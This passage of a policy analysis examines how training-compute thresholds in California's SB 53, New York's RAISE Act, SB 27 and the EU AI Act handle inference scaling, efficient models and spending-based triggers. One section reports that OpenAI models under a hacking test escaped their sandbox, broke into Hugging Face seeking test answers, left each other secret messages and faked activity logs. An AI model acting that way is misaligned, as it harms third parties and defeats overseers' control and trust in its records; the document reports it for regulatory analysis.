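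In mathematics and coding, the starting model can be smaller still. At the most favourable of Pistillo and Villalobos's rates, a model trained with 10^22 FLOP could match one trained with 10^26 by using a million times its normal inference compute. At the same price, each such answer would cost about $13.

Ord finds the recurring cost of inference somewhat reassuring. If a new model needs 100 times as much inference, a company can run it on only a hundredth as many tasks with the same chips, so its first effects on society are smaller. Stealing the model is also less useful, because the thief still has to pay for inference, as does anyone who downloads an open-weight model. These arguments are strong for harms that require millions of uses, such as replacing large numbers of workers. They are much weaker for a single cyberattack or weapon, which may require only a few thousand good answers,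 and those are the harms that SB 53 defines as catastrophic.

### Proposals to regulate inference

Ord concludes that inference scaling "threatens to break this entire approach" of training-compute thresholds. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP could perform like one trained with 10^27 if its user used 10,000 times as much inference compute. Ord also suggests that OpenAI's deep research tool, which is based on o3, may already have outperformed a system pre-trained with 10^26 FLOP while technically falling below the 10^26 threshold.

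The conclusion is right about a threshold meant to mark a fixed level of danger, because no single number of training operations can mark that level if a user can raise a model's performance by two orders of magnitude after the developer finishes counting. It is too strong for a threshold that only identifies the leading models, since those models also benefit from inference.

Erben and colleagues defend leaving inference compute out of the threshold by arguing that the threshold is aimed at the model's developer, while companies further down the supply chain decide how to use inference compute. This argument fits open-weight models, but it fits less well when a developer such as OpenAI sells access to its own reasoning models and decides how long they can run.

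The European count should still include inference whose output is used for training. A developer might use a great deal of inference to produce unusually good solutions, train the model on them, and repeat the process with the improved model. AlphaGo Zero learned this way, and Ord thinks the method could lead to very rapid progress in language models. The guidelines don't address training on answers that a developer originally generated for paying users, but the rule on private synthetic data, read literally, would cover them.

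Pistillo and Villalobos propose converting excess inference compute into training compute and adding it to the total. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP and run at 1,000 times its normal inference would then count as if it had been trained with 10^26 FLOP. They acknowledge that the extra cost of inference may make the loophole unattractive, and that in mathematics and coding a regulator would have to watch hundreds of much smaller models. The conversion also depends on the task, so the same model could be above the threshold for programming and below it for history. Its status could even change because one customer sampled more.

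Ord raises that last difficulty against any combined threshold, because current laws identify potentially dangerous models, while a combined count would have to identify dangerous uses of them. Ord suggests a possible fix, which is to keep 10^26 FLOP for ordinary models and set a lower threshold, such as 10^24, for models whose post-training lets them benefit from heavy inference. This would be much easier to apply, because the developer knows before release how it trained the model. It would also cover DeepSeek's R1. But Ellis-Mohr and colleagues list Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI among the companies that had adopted reasoning models by 2025. Reasoning is now so common that the lower threshold would apply to most of the serious language models, which would amount to cutting California's threshold a hundredfold.

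A law could instead limit each model's total inference compute or require that it be reported, but that total mostly measures how popular the model is. The 10,000 difficult problems in the earlier example would take about 1.8 × 10^21 FLOP. The same model, giving a billion ordinary answers a day, would use that much in about 15 minutes.

Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, prefers monitoring to another fixed threshold. Regulators would track several inputs to AI progress, including data, inference compute and new algorithms, and require more transparency from companies. Caputo also doubts that the AI Act's reference to "cumulative" training compute can be read to cover the main source of reasoning models' capability. The wording covers compute used for these models' reinforcement learning, but not for their inference.

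Such monitoring would have to connect usage to a particular model and purpose. Ansari points out that a large training run usually belongs to one identifiable customer who rents many chips for a long time, while inference consists of a vast number of small requests, many sent by other programs. A provider that receives 1,000 requests may not know whether they are 1,000 attempts at one problem or questions from 1,000 people. A user can also divide the work among many accounts, or among agents that run on different companies' models, so that no provider sees the whole task. Learning what the requests are for would mean inspecting their content, which intrudes on privacy far more than recording the length of a training run.

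Ansari reviews 20 ways of monitoring, verifying or restricting inference and finds that the basic technology for 15 of them is already in commercial use, assuming that the company cooperates and the user has limited skill. None of the 20 would be adequate against a capable state running the model itself, and companies have little control over people who run open-weight models on their own hardware.

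For models that a developer hosts, a narrower rule based on the largest amount of inference the developer offers for a single request could avoid much of the attribution problem. The developer chooses this limit and can report it before release. A regulator could then require capability tests at that limit instead of at the model's ordinary setting. Users could still combine many requests, so the tests would also need to account for repeated sampling.

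## What California's 10^26 line covered in 2026

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and two events that year tested it. In July, OpenAI revealed that models it was testing had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, and a state official later said that SB 53 did not require a report. That case mostly concerns the law's definition of a reportable incident rather than its compute threshold. In December, Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it had released that year used less than 10^26 FLOP, which is direct evidence that the threshold misses highly capable models.

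### Claude models below the threshold

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who works on safety as the company's models scale up, made the disclosure in a post on 4 December, writing that outsiders generally overestimate how much compute Anthropic uses for training. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report on the post, the models below 10^26 include some that advanced the frontier of AI capabilities, and some used considerably less compute. McCandlish credited many recent gains to better algorithms, not only to more compute. McCandlish expects that progress could speed up even if training runs hardly grow, because AI systems are starting to do more of the algorithm research.

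None of these models is a frontier model under SB 53, so the law did not require Anthropic to publish transparency reports for them or to assess them for catastrophic risk in its safety framework.

In early 2025, Anthropic told Ethan Mollick, a professor who writes about AI, that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, but that future models would be much bigger (statement reproduced in Willison 2025). At Heim and Koessler's low price for compute, $30 million would buy about 4 × 10^25 FLOP. Nearly two years later, most new Claude models were still below 10^26, although they could do far more.

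McCandlish did not publish a total for any model or list which models were below the threshold. backslashN (2026) reports in *backslashN's Shortform*, a follow-up post on the forum LessWrong, that McCandlish confirmed the figures include post-training and reinforcement learning. Anthropic therefore did not get below 10^26 by counting only pre-training.

Other counting choices could still matter. McCandlish's figures may or may not include the compute used to generate synthetic data, which SB 53 doesn't mention. They probably exclude the compute used to train any larger model that served as a teacher. If a Claude model learned from a larger one, some of what looks like algorithmic progress came from the compute Anthropic used to train the teacher.

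The missing totals also limit what outsiders can learn from the loss curve that Kaplan published for Anthropic's models on the same day. Researchers could estimate how much more efficient Anthropic's pre-training had become if they had each model's pre-training compute as well as its loss. They can't tell from the loss alone how much of the improvement came from using more compute.

Anthropic's figures may not be typical of the industry. McCandlish said that the company believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, though he acknowledged that it cannot see their training data. If so, competitors used more compute to train models of similar capability, and California's threshold covers more of those models. This is why McCandlish expects Anthropic's proposed 10^25 threshold to affect Anthropic more than most other developers. Anthropic has some commercial interest in appearing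 efficient, but it made this claim while supporting a rule that would regulate more of its own models.

### How much compute the leading models use

Four days before the disclosure, David Sacks had argued that leading models use roughly 10^27 FLOP, a hundred times the 10^25 threshold Anthropic proposes. If he meant the largest models, this is consistent with McCandlish's statement that most Claude models were below 10^26. But some models that advanced the frontier used less than 10^26 FLOP, so the proposed threshold is more than a tenth of their compute, rather than the hundredth Sacks's figure implies.

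Vladimir Nesov, who publishes estimates of AI training runs, tried to work out which models McCandlish meant in a reply to backslashN. Nesov guesses that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, were above 10^26 and that Claude Opus 5.5 probably was too. Nesov thinks Opus 4.5 to 4.8 were probably below it, and that Opus 5.0 may have been below it as well.

Nesov had previously estimated that the Opus 4 models took about 3 × 10^26 FLOP. The revised guess has fewer active parameters (450 billion instead of 650 billion) and half as many training tokens for each one (60 instead of 120). Using the usual formula, 6ND, the two sets of assumptions give:

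- Earlier guess: 6 × (650 × 10^9) × (78 × 10^12) ≈ 3.0 × 10^26 FLOP
- Revised guess: 6 × (450 × 10^9) × (27 × 10^12) ≈ 7.3 × 10^25 FLOP

The revision cuts the estimate by a little more than a factor of four, from three times California's threshold to about three quarters of it. Nesov reaches much the same reduction by halving the assumed number of chips and assuming that Anthropic trained with 16-bit instead of 8-bit arithmetic, which halves the operations each chip performs. Nesov had no new information about the model's design and chose the new values partly to fit McCandlish's statement, so they don't independently confirm it. They do show how uncertain outside estimates were, even for one of the best-known models.

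| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (2025) | Below 10^26 | Anthropic's statement |
| Most Claude models released in 2026 | Below 10^26 | Anthropic's statement |
| Claude Opus 4 models | About 7 × 10^25 | Calculated from Nesov's revised guess |
| Claude Fable 5.0 | About 3 × 10^26 | Nesov's working assumption |
| Anthropic's next larger model | About 1.5 × 10^27 | Nesov's forecast |
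| "Leading models" | About 10^27 | Sacks's claim |

By Nesov's numbers, Sacks's figure is too high for Anthropic's best models of 2026 but close for the larger model the company may train next. Anthropic has delayed that model's pre-training until January 2027.

Nesov also infers from the published loss curves that Anthropic and OpenAI often continue pre-training a model after its first release. Because SB 53 counts that later training, a model first released at 7.3 × 10^25 FLOP would become a frontier model once further training added more than 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP.

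A company's total spending on compute is a poor guide to the size of any one training run, because it also covers serving customers and experiments that never become part of a released model. In *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Epoch AI's Josh You puts Anthropic's bill for computing and infrastructure at almost $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million for all of 2023. A 10^26 training run costs about $70 million at Heim and Koessler's low price, or 0.7% of that quarter's spending. Even if the true cost were five times higher, Anthropic could afford many such runs a year.

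Outsiders can't say exactly which Claude models SB 53 covered in 2026, because the law doesn't require developers to state a model's training compute, and developers may publish a safety report whether or not the law requires one. McCandlish acknowledged that the leading laboratories keep these figures secret for competitive reasons and that disclosure has a downside for Anthropic.

### The Hugging Face incident

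OpenAI was testing internally how well its models could hack. It had turned off the filters that normally stop them from carrying out cyberattacks and had isolated them from the internet, apart from one internal service. The models found a flaw in that service, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face. By OpenAI's account, they had reasoned that Hugging Face might be storing the answers to the test. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model that OpenAI had not yet released. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI traced the attack to its own test.

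An investigation by the research organisation METR found that about 700 software agents took part in the attack, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Agents also left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. OpenAI limited the investigators to an 18-day period, though it had noticed irregular activity as early as May. The investigators also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked.

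At a hearing of the Assembly's privacy committee on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53. The law sets a minimum level of harm for reportable incidents as well as the 10^26 compute threshold, so Snow was not necessarily referring to compute. A spokesperson for the same office cited the kind of incident rather than the size of the model, explaining that the law wasn't meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable.

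Of the four kinds of critical safety incident the law defines, two involve death or bodily injury, either after someone accesses a model's weights without permission or after the developer loses control of the model. A third is harm from a catastrophic risk that has occurred, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. The intrusion at Hugging Face was serious, but nobody has reported harm of that kind from it.

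The remaining kind of incident doesn't require any injury. It occurs when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially greater catastrophic risk. The law exempts deception during an evaluation designed to bring it out. KQED reports that SB 53 expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

That reading of the exception is open to argument. OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking, and a lawyer could argue that the test was not meant to produce faked activity logs. The state would still have to conclude that the deception demonstrated a materially greater catastrophic risk. The office of Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, says it is unclear whether the law required companies to report any of the past year's incidents, including this one, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *What Counts as Catastrophic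 Risk?* (2026). Snow's statement was an official's interpretation of the law, and no court has ruled on it.

### Whether the compute threshold was to blame

According to IT之家, McCandlish instead said that relying on the compute threshold alone had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation. This could be the legal reason only if every model involved was below 10^26 FLOP, because SB 53's incident rules apply to frontier models. OpenAI has not published the training compute of GPT-5.6 Sol or of the unreleased model, so outsiders cannot rule out this explanation.

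SB 53 treats a company as a frontier developer once it starts a training run that it intends to take past 10^26 FLOP, but it defines a frontier model by the compute already used. If OpenAI tested an early version of the unreleased model at 8 × 10^25 FLOP, that version may not yet have been a frontier model, even if OpenAI planned to train it much further. A dangerous model can therefore fall below a compute threshold during development and exceed it by release.

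There is better evidence that the incident definition was the cause. OpenAI knows how much compute its models used, and in August it asked California to change the law. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, the company wanted SB 53 to cover frontier models during training and evaluation, as well as conduct that could get past another company's security and expose that company's confidential information. If all the models in the incident had been below 10^26, this amendment would not have covered the event that prompted it. OpenAI may have had other reasons not to ask for a lower compute threshold, so this is only indirect evidence that at least one of the models was above 10^26.

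State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, told Mission Local that the earlier bill would have covered the incident. SB 1047's compute test was no broader than SB 53's, so if he is right, the bills treat the incident differently because of their other clauses.

A remark by Bauer-Kahan at the August hearing could support McCandlish's explanation. She said it was "no secret" that no frontier company met SB 53's thresholds when the law passed. Mission Local takes this to mean the level of danger that requires an incident report, but she could also have meant compute. Even if she did, the remark describes companies in September 2025, not the models that OpenAI was testing the following summer.

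California's Government Operations Agency published the state's own review, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, in November after consulting four outside experts and the Office of Emergency Services. Its recommendations, summarised in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), would require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, and would make companies report more kinds of safety incident. Both changes address the gap KQED identified, since the Hugging Face attack happened during development and fell outside the existing definition of a safety incident.

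The review also recommends that the state set baseline standards for all AI companies. Those standards could apply to developers whose models are all below 10^26, which suggests that the review found SB 53's coverage too narrow. But the Governor's summary does not mention the compute threshold or attribute the missing Hugging Face report to it. The summary supports McCandlish's broader point that the law should reach more models, but it does not directly support the claim that the threshold kept this incident from being reportable.

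The effect of each possible amendment makes the difference clearer. The table assumes that Snow interpreted the current incident definition correctly.

| Would a developer have to report an incident like this one? | Model above 10^26 FLOP | Model between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 as it stands | No | No |
| Threshold lowered to 10^25, same incident definition | No | No |
| Same threshold, wider incident definition | Yes | No |
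| Both changes | Yes | Yes |

Lowering the compute threshold alone would not have required a report, however large OpenAI's models were. Widening the definition of an incident would have been enough if at least one model involved was above 10^26. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, also treats the law's coverage of companies and the state's handling of incident information as separate design choices. Assembly Bill 1, which Bauer-Kahan introduced in December, would change both.

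Legislators would have reason to change both the compute threshold and the incident definition even if the threshold played no part in the OpenAI case. Anthropic and Meta also disclosed incidents in 2026 where their models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, and Mission Local reports that SB 53 did not cover those either. Many Claude models were below 10^26, so a wider incident definition could still fail to cover the next incident at Anthropic.

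Better training methods would make this more likely. Nesov suggests that techniques introduced in 2026 may let a developer get the same result with about a third of the compute. If Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP, those techniques could produce an equally capable model with about 10^26 FLOP. SB 53 applies only above that threshold, so a developer whose training run was slightly smaller would have no duty to report incidents involving the model, however broadly the state defined them.

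## Training cost, revenue and research spending as triggers

Most of the Claude models released in 2026 fell below California's compute threshold, but a test based on Anthropic's budget would have covered the company no matter how efficiently it trained its models. Legislators have tried several such tests, always alongside a compute threshold.

| Law or bill | Money test | What it decides |
|---|---|---|
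| SB 1047, California (vetoed 2024) | Training run worth more than $100 million | Which models the bill covers |
| RAISE Act, New York, as first signed | The same, plus more than $100 million spent in total on training frontier models | Which models and developers the law covers |
| SB 53, and the RAISE Act as amended | Revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year | Which frontier developers have the full duties |
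| SB 27, California (introduced December 2026) | More than $1 billion spent on frontier research in 12 months | Which developers must limit the pace of their research |

### From operations to dollars

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered a model only if its training took more than 10^26 operations and the computing was worth more than $100 million. The developer had to price the computing at the average market rate for cloud computing when training began, regardless of what it had paid. A company that trains on its own chips, as Google does, could not have escaped the bill by reporting a low internal cost. But cloud companies charge much less per hour on a year-long contract than on an hourly rental, and the bill let the developer make its own reasonable assessment of the average.

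To convert operations into dollars, start with how much a chip does in an hour. Nvidia's H100 has a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic. (This is the "dense" figure. Manufacturers also advertise a speed twice as high, which assumes the chip can skip half the numbers.) At 40% utilisation:

989 × 10^12 × 0.4 × 3,600 ≈ 1.42 × 10^18 FLOP per chip-hour

A run of 10^26 FLOP therefore takes about 70 million chip-hours, which cost $140 million at $2 an hour. Scaling DeepSeek-V3's reported chip-hours to 10^26 FLOP gives a similar cost of about $160 million at the same rate. Heim and Koessler's lower estimate of $70 million corresponds to renting H100s for about $1 an hour.

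Nvidia's newer B200 has a 16-bit peak of about 2.25 × 10^15 operations per second, and twice that in 8-bit arithmetic. The rental prices below are illustrative, because real prices vary with the contract and chip supply. The last column gives the hourly price at which a 10^26 run costs $100 million.

| Chip and arithmetic | Chip-hours for 10^26 FLOP | Price per hour | Cost of the run | Price at which it costs $100 million |
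|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100, 16-bit | 70 million | $2 | $140 million | $1.42 |
| B200, 16-bit | 31 million | $4 | $123 million | $3.24 |
| B200, 16-bit | 31 million | $3 | $93 million | $3.24 |
| B200, 8-bit | 15 million | $4 | $62 million | $6.48 |

The 8-bit row is optimistic because it assumes the chips still reach 40% of a much higher peak. Even so, the same 10^26 operations can cost more or less than SB 1047's $100 million threshold, depending on the chip, the rental price and the number format.

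### How cheaper chips shrink a law's scope

When a law sets both a compute threshold and a cost threshold, the one that is harder to meet is the effective threshold. At $140 million for 10^26 FLOP, $100 million buys about 7 × 10^25 FLOP, so nearly every model above a 10^26 FLOP threshold also meets a $100 million cost threshold. If the computation a dollar buys keeps doubling every two years, the cost threshold will become the harder one to meet after about a year.

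| Years from the start | Cost of 10^26 FLOP | Smallest run that meets both tests |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $140 million | 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP |
| 2 | $70 million | 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP |
| 4 | $35 million | 2.9 × 10^26 FLOP |
| 6 | $17.5 million | 5.7 × 10^26 FLOP |

Suppose a developer trains a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP at the start of this period. The run costs $280 million, so the law covers the model. Four years later, a second developer pays $70 million for the same amount of compute, and the law does not cover its model. The second model is probably more capable, because training methods will have improved.

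SB 1047 would have made this drift slightly worse by raising its $100 million cost threshold each year with consumer prices. Four years of 3% inflation would raise the threshold to about $113 million and increase the smallest covered run from 2.9 × 10^26 to 3.2 × 10^26 FLOP.

The bill also let a state agency change the compute threshold from 2027 onward, but let it adjust the $100 million cost threshold only for inflation. If the agency had lowered the compute threshold to 10^25 operations to keep up with better algorithms, a training run of that size would still have been exempt, because it costs about $14 million. A law that covered models meeting either test would avoid this problem, because a model above the compute threshold would be covered regardless of its training cost.

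As passed by the legislature, New York's RAISE Act defined a frontier model as one that exceeded both 10^26 operations and $100 million in cost, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025). A developer counted as large once it had spent more than $100 million in total on training such models. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the 2026 amendment, removed both cost tests before they took effect and adopted California's revenue test.

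Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, a law firm's summary, describes the new definition of a large developer as narrower. A start-up that had spent $150 million on frontier models but earned only $100 million a year would no longer count as a large developer. But the amendment broadened the definition of a frontier model, which now includes a model trained with 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP for $90 million that the original text would have excluded.

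### Revenue

SB 53 had no revenue test for most of its time in the legislature. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's July analysis, *SB 53* (2025), records that the bill's author agreed to a $100 million revenue test to spare smaller start-ups. Anthropic had recently suggested the same figure. By September the author had raised it to $500 million to address opponents' concerns, according to a later analysis by the committee.

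The July analysis presents the revenue test as a response to the California working group's warning that compute alone is an imperfect basis for deciding whom to regulate. The test addresses only half of that concern, because requiring a second condition on top of a compute threshold can narrow a law's coverage but can't widen it.

Revenue does have practical advantages, since companies already record it and it doesn't depend on chip prices or model design. SB 53 directs the state's Department of Technology to favour definitions that are simple, that developers can apply before training starts and that outsiders can verify, according to AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025). Revenue easily meets the first two criteria, and it meets the third for companies that publish their accounts.

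SB 53's revenue test is based on the previous calendar year, so a frontier developer that earns $400 million in 2026 and $4 billion in 2027 doesn't take on the full duties until January 2028. A well-funded laboratory doesn't take them on for as long as it has nothing to sell. A forum post on the federal bills, *Congress moves at tech pace*, calls this gap the "Ilya loophole", presumably after Ilya Sutskever, whose company Safe Superintelligence raised large sums before it had a product.

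The loophole for developers with little revenue was widest in the House discussion draft, because its $50 million revenue floor applied to every duty. The later FRONTIER Act dropped that floor for its basic duties. *Congress moves at tech pace* lists the threshold for the safety framework and yearly audit as $50 million in revenue plus $1 billion in AI development spending over 36 months. The highest tier, at $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending, would cover roughly five companies. If a developer has to meet both figures, a laboratory without revenue would owe no framework or audit, however much it spent.

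### Research spending and SB 27

A test based on research spending would cover that laboratory. It would also count much of the spending that the cost of a single training run excludes, such as experiments, abandoned runs and researchers' pay. Spending on these can move in the opposite direction from spending on the final run, as it probably did with GPT-5.

State Senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, on 7 December 2026. The state's Attorney General is a co-sponsor (Mowshowitz, 2026, *RTFB*). The bill's main restrictions apply to a "very large frontier developer", meaning a company that has spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research and development in the past 12 months, including compute and staff pay, and has trained at least one model with more than 10^25 FLOP (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *Analyzing SB 27*). Lifland and colleagues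 support the bill and advised one of its co-sponsors.

The spending test almost entirely determines which companies are covered here. At $14 million a run, $1 billion would pay for about 70 training runs of 10^25 FLOP, so few companies could meet the spending test without also meeting the compute test.

From April 2027, SB 27 would cap the share of compute that a covered company may use for frontier research. After each change to a frontier model's weights, the company would also have to wait before using the model to automate its own frontier research. During the wait, it could still train, test and sell the model, or use it for safety and security work. The bill doesn't yet specify the cap or the length of the wait. A limit on how a company divides its compute can't apply to one model at a time, so a bill of this kind has to regulate the developer.

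The compute threshold still matters because both restrictions exempt models below 10^25 FLOP. Lifland and colleagues consider this exemption one of the bill's two main weaknesses and recommend removing or revising it. If the waiting period lasted several months, a company could train a new model just below the threshold and use it for research immediately. Better algorithms might make that model more capable than the older, larger models whose waiting period had ended.

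The $1 billion also includes only spending on models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. If a company spent $1.6 billion on research, including $700 million on smaller models, only $900 million would count and the company would escape the cap. As smaller models improve, companies can move more research to them with little disadvantage.

### Regulating the developer instead of the model

In a Carnegie Endowment paper, *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose that frontier AI statutes cover large developers, not particular models or their uses. Anthropic's rising compute bill is good evidence for this approach. Training has become cheaper, but the company has spent the savings, and much more, on further research and serving customers. A threshold based on its size or research budget would have covered it throughout.

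Some of the risks also come from how a company behaves, whichever model is involved. The attack on Hugging Face, for example, happened because of how OpenAI ran a test. Protecting model weights and supervising agents inside the company also depend on the company's conduct. A developer-based law could set duties for testing, security and supervision without requiring anyone to first count the operations used to train each model.

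SB 53 came close to being such a law. The July analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes a version in which a company became a large developer by training one model above 10^26 FLOP. The company's safety protocol then had to cover all its foundation models, and the company had to explain why it left out any model it considered to pose no material catastrophic risk. A single Claude model above the threshold would have brought Anthropic's smaller models within the law. The September version limited these duties to models above the threshold.

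The July wording also addresses a common worry that regulating companies would force them to produce a risk assessment for every minor product. A developer could explain in a sentence why it had excluded a small translation model, but would find it harder to explain excluding a model that outperformed last year's flagship.

### Who would escape

A developer-based law can miss a capable model from a small firm. Pre-training DeepSeek-V3 cost about $5.3 million in chip time, at $2 per chip-hour. DeepSeek's total research budget was certainly larger, but a firm doesn't need to spend $1 billion a year to match a model that a bigger rival released earlier. A research-spending threshold also applies unevenly across countries, because the same research costs less where salaries are lower.

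How much this matters depends on the law's purpose. SB 27 is meant to slow the companies at the front, and a firm reproducing last year's results is not one of them. But if a law is meant to stop anyone from releasing a model that can help make a biological weapon, the developer's budget is nearly irrelevant.

Companies could also structure themselves to stay below a financial threshold. SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act count the combined revenue of affiliates (companies under common control), so a large corporation can't avoid the test by moving its AI work into a subsidiary. But an investor that funds a laboratory without controlling it is not an affiliate, so its revenue doesn't count. New York's definition of a "person" includes joint ventures and groups acting in concert, which should make it harder for several firms to split one project among themselves.

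An earlier print of the RAISE Act, published by the New York State Senate, had two clauses that are not in the amended law. If a developer sold all its rights in a frontier model, the buyer became the large developer and took on the duties. Courts could also hold affiliated companies jointly liable if the companies had set up their structure to avoid liability and that structure would prevent the state from recovering penalties.

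SB 27 raises a related problem with contractors. Lifland and colleagues point out that a start-up could use a covered company's newest model for AI research without a waiting period and without adding to that company's capped compute. The company might then obtain the results through a contract or an acquisition.

Spending is harder to audit than revenue because someone has to decide which work counts as frontier research. An engineer may split the week between a new model and the billing system, and the same chips may run experiments at night and serve customers during the day. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) proposes seven principles for accounting standards, meant to limit gaming without discouraging developers from reducing risk. Those aims can conflict. A company near the $1 billion threshold has a reason to do less safety testing if it counts towards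 the total, and to describe other research as safety testing if it doesn't.

Open-weight models are the hardest case for a spending test. Under New York's law, companies that only use, host or build applications on other developers' models are not frontier developers, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). That is sensible for a firm that adds a chatbot to its website, but a firm could also download a model that cost another company $1 billion to develop, spend $10 million making it better at cyberattacks, and release the result. Its research spending would be $10 million. The European compute count includes the compute used to train the original model, at least once a modification is large enough. SB 27's spending test does not include the original developer's spending, and including it would require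 figures from that developer's accounts.

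## Changing the number, designating models and testing capability

Legislators who want to keep regulating models rather than developers' budgets can move the compute threshold or add a different trigger. Four hypothetical models help to compare these options. Each is as good at hacking as a model that took 2 × 10^26 FLOP to train a year earlier.

- The efficient model took 7 × 10^25 FLOP, because its developer had better algorithms.
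- The distilled student took 3 × 10^25 FLOP and learned from a larger model that its developer never released.
- The fine-tuned model comes from a small firm, which downloaded an open-weight model trained with 4 × 10^25 FLOP and added 2 × 10^23 FLOP of training on hacking.
- The heavy-inference model took only 10^24 FLOP, but its users have it make 1,000 attempts at each problem and keep the best one.

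California's 10^26 threshold misses all of them.

### Moving the number

A threshold of 10^25 FLOP, which Anthropic now favours, would cover the efficient model and the student. The fine-tuned model, at 4.02 × 10^25 FLOP, would also exceed it, but SB 53 is unclear on whether the small firm would count as a frontier developer. To cover the heavy-inference model, California would have to set the threshold below 10^24. A run of that size costs about $700,000 at Heim and Koessler's low price, so the law would reach many start-ups and some university groups.

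Lowering the threshold also works only for a time. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, a developer could match the efficient model with less than 10^25 FLOP after about 1.8 years. If it falls sixfold a year, this would take about 1.1 years.

The number of models above any fixed threshold keeps growing. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will have exceeded 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 will have exceeded 10^26. At both ends of these ranges, the lower threshold covers a little more than twice as many models. The paper also forecasts that each year will add more models than the year before. It dates from April 2025, before Anthropic disclosed that most of its 2026 models were below 10^26 FLOP. If other developers also keep most of their models below 10^26, the higher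 threshold will cover fewer models than forecast.

Whether to raise or lower the threshold depends on its purpose. If it is meant to cover only the leading models, it has to rise, because the largest training runs have been growing about fivefold a year. A threshold meant to mark a given capability has to fall, because the compute needed to reach that capability has been falling. Starting from 10^26 FLOP, the first threshold would rise to 2.5 × 10^27 after two years, while the second would drop to about 1.1 × 10^25, assuming efficiency improves threefold a year. Transformer calls the choice "a tricky debate" and leaves it open.

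Erben and colleagues would use compute to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models, because improving algorithms make it increasingly hard to track a capability level with a FLOP count. This goal is workable and spares small developers, but it leaves out all four models in the example. Hooker's complaint that nobody had justified 10^25 or 10^26 would also apply to a new threshold, unless legislators first found out what models near it can do.

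In the EU, the European Commission can change the threshold without a new law. Article 51(3) of the AI Act requires it to amend the threshold by delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation, when technical developments make that necessary. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, then have three months to object, and either can extend the period by another three. Kumar and Manning note that the Commission can raise or lower the threshold. The Act lists better algorithms and more efficient hardware as examples of reasons to update the threshold, which should reflect the state of the art. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it, but keeping up with the state of the art might mean raising it.

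California's process is slower. The state's Department of Technology must report every year from 2027 on whether the definitions need changing, as the Carnegie Endowment (2025) explains. It can recommend changes, but only legislators can enact them. If the department recommended a lower threshold in January and legislators passed it that September, it might take effect the following January. If efficiency tripled each year, developers would by then need only a third of the compute the department had assumed.

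*The California Report* advised legislators to provide for replacing the metric as well as updating its value.

### A threshold relative to the largest run

A law could define its threshold as a fraction of the largest training run so far, so that it would not need regular amendments. Kumar and Manning examined a rule that covers every model within a factor of ten of the largest run. Their median forecast is that it would add 14 to 16 models a year from 2025 to 2028, with little growth in the annual number. This is close to the number Erben and colleagues want regulators to look at.

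A relative rule also suits the AI Act's definition of high-impact capabilities, which compares a model with the most advanced ones. It works much worse for harms that depend on a fixed level of skill. Suppose a new capability first appears in the largest training run, which uses ten times as much compute as the relative threshold. If the threshold rises fivefold a year and the compute needed for the capability falls threefold a year, the margin shrinks 15-fold a year and disappears after about ten months. A fixed threshold that started at the same level would cover the capability for 2.1 years.

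If David Sacks is right that leading models take about 10^27 FLOP, a threshold set at a tenth of the largest training run would be 10^26 FLOP and would miss the same four models that California's rule misses today. Setting it at one-fiftieth would lower it to 2 × 10^25 FLOP and cover three of the four for now, but it would rise with the next larger run.

If a threshold were set at a tenth of the largest training run, a single company could raise it for everyone. A run of 10^28 FLOP would move the threshold to 10^27 FLOP and release most of that company's rivals from their duties, although their models would be just as capable as before. Developers would also need to know the size of the largest run before they started training, and the leading companies keep that figure secret. A regulator could collect the totals confidentially and announce the threshold once a year, but this would still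 reveal roughly how large the biggest run was.

### Adjusting compute for efficiency

A law could keep the same threshold but change what developers compare with it. Developers would multiply training compute by a factor for how much methods have improved since a base year, and compare the result, called effective compute, with the threshold.

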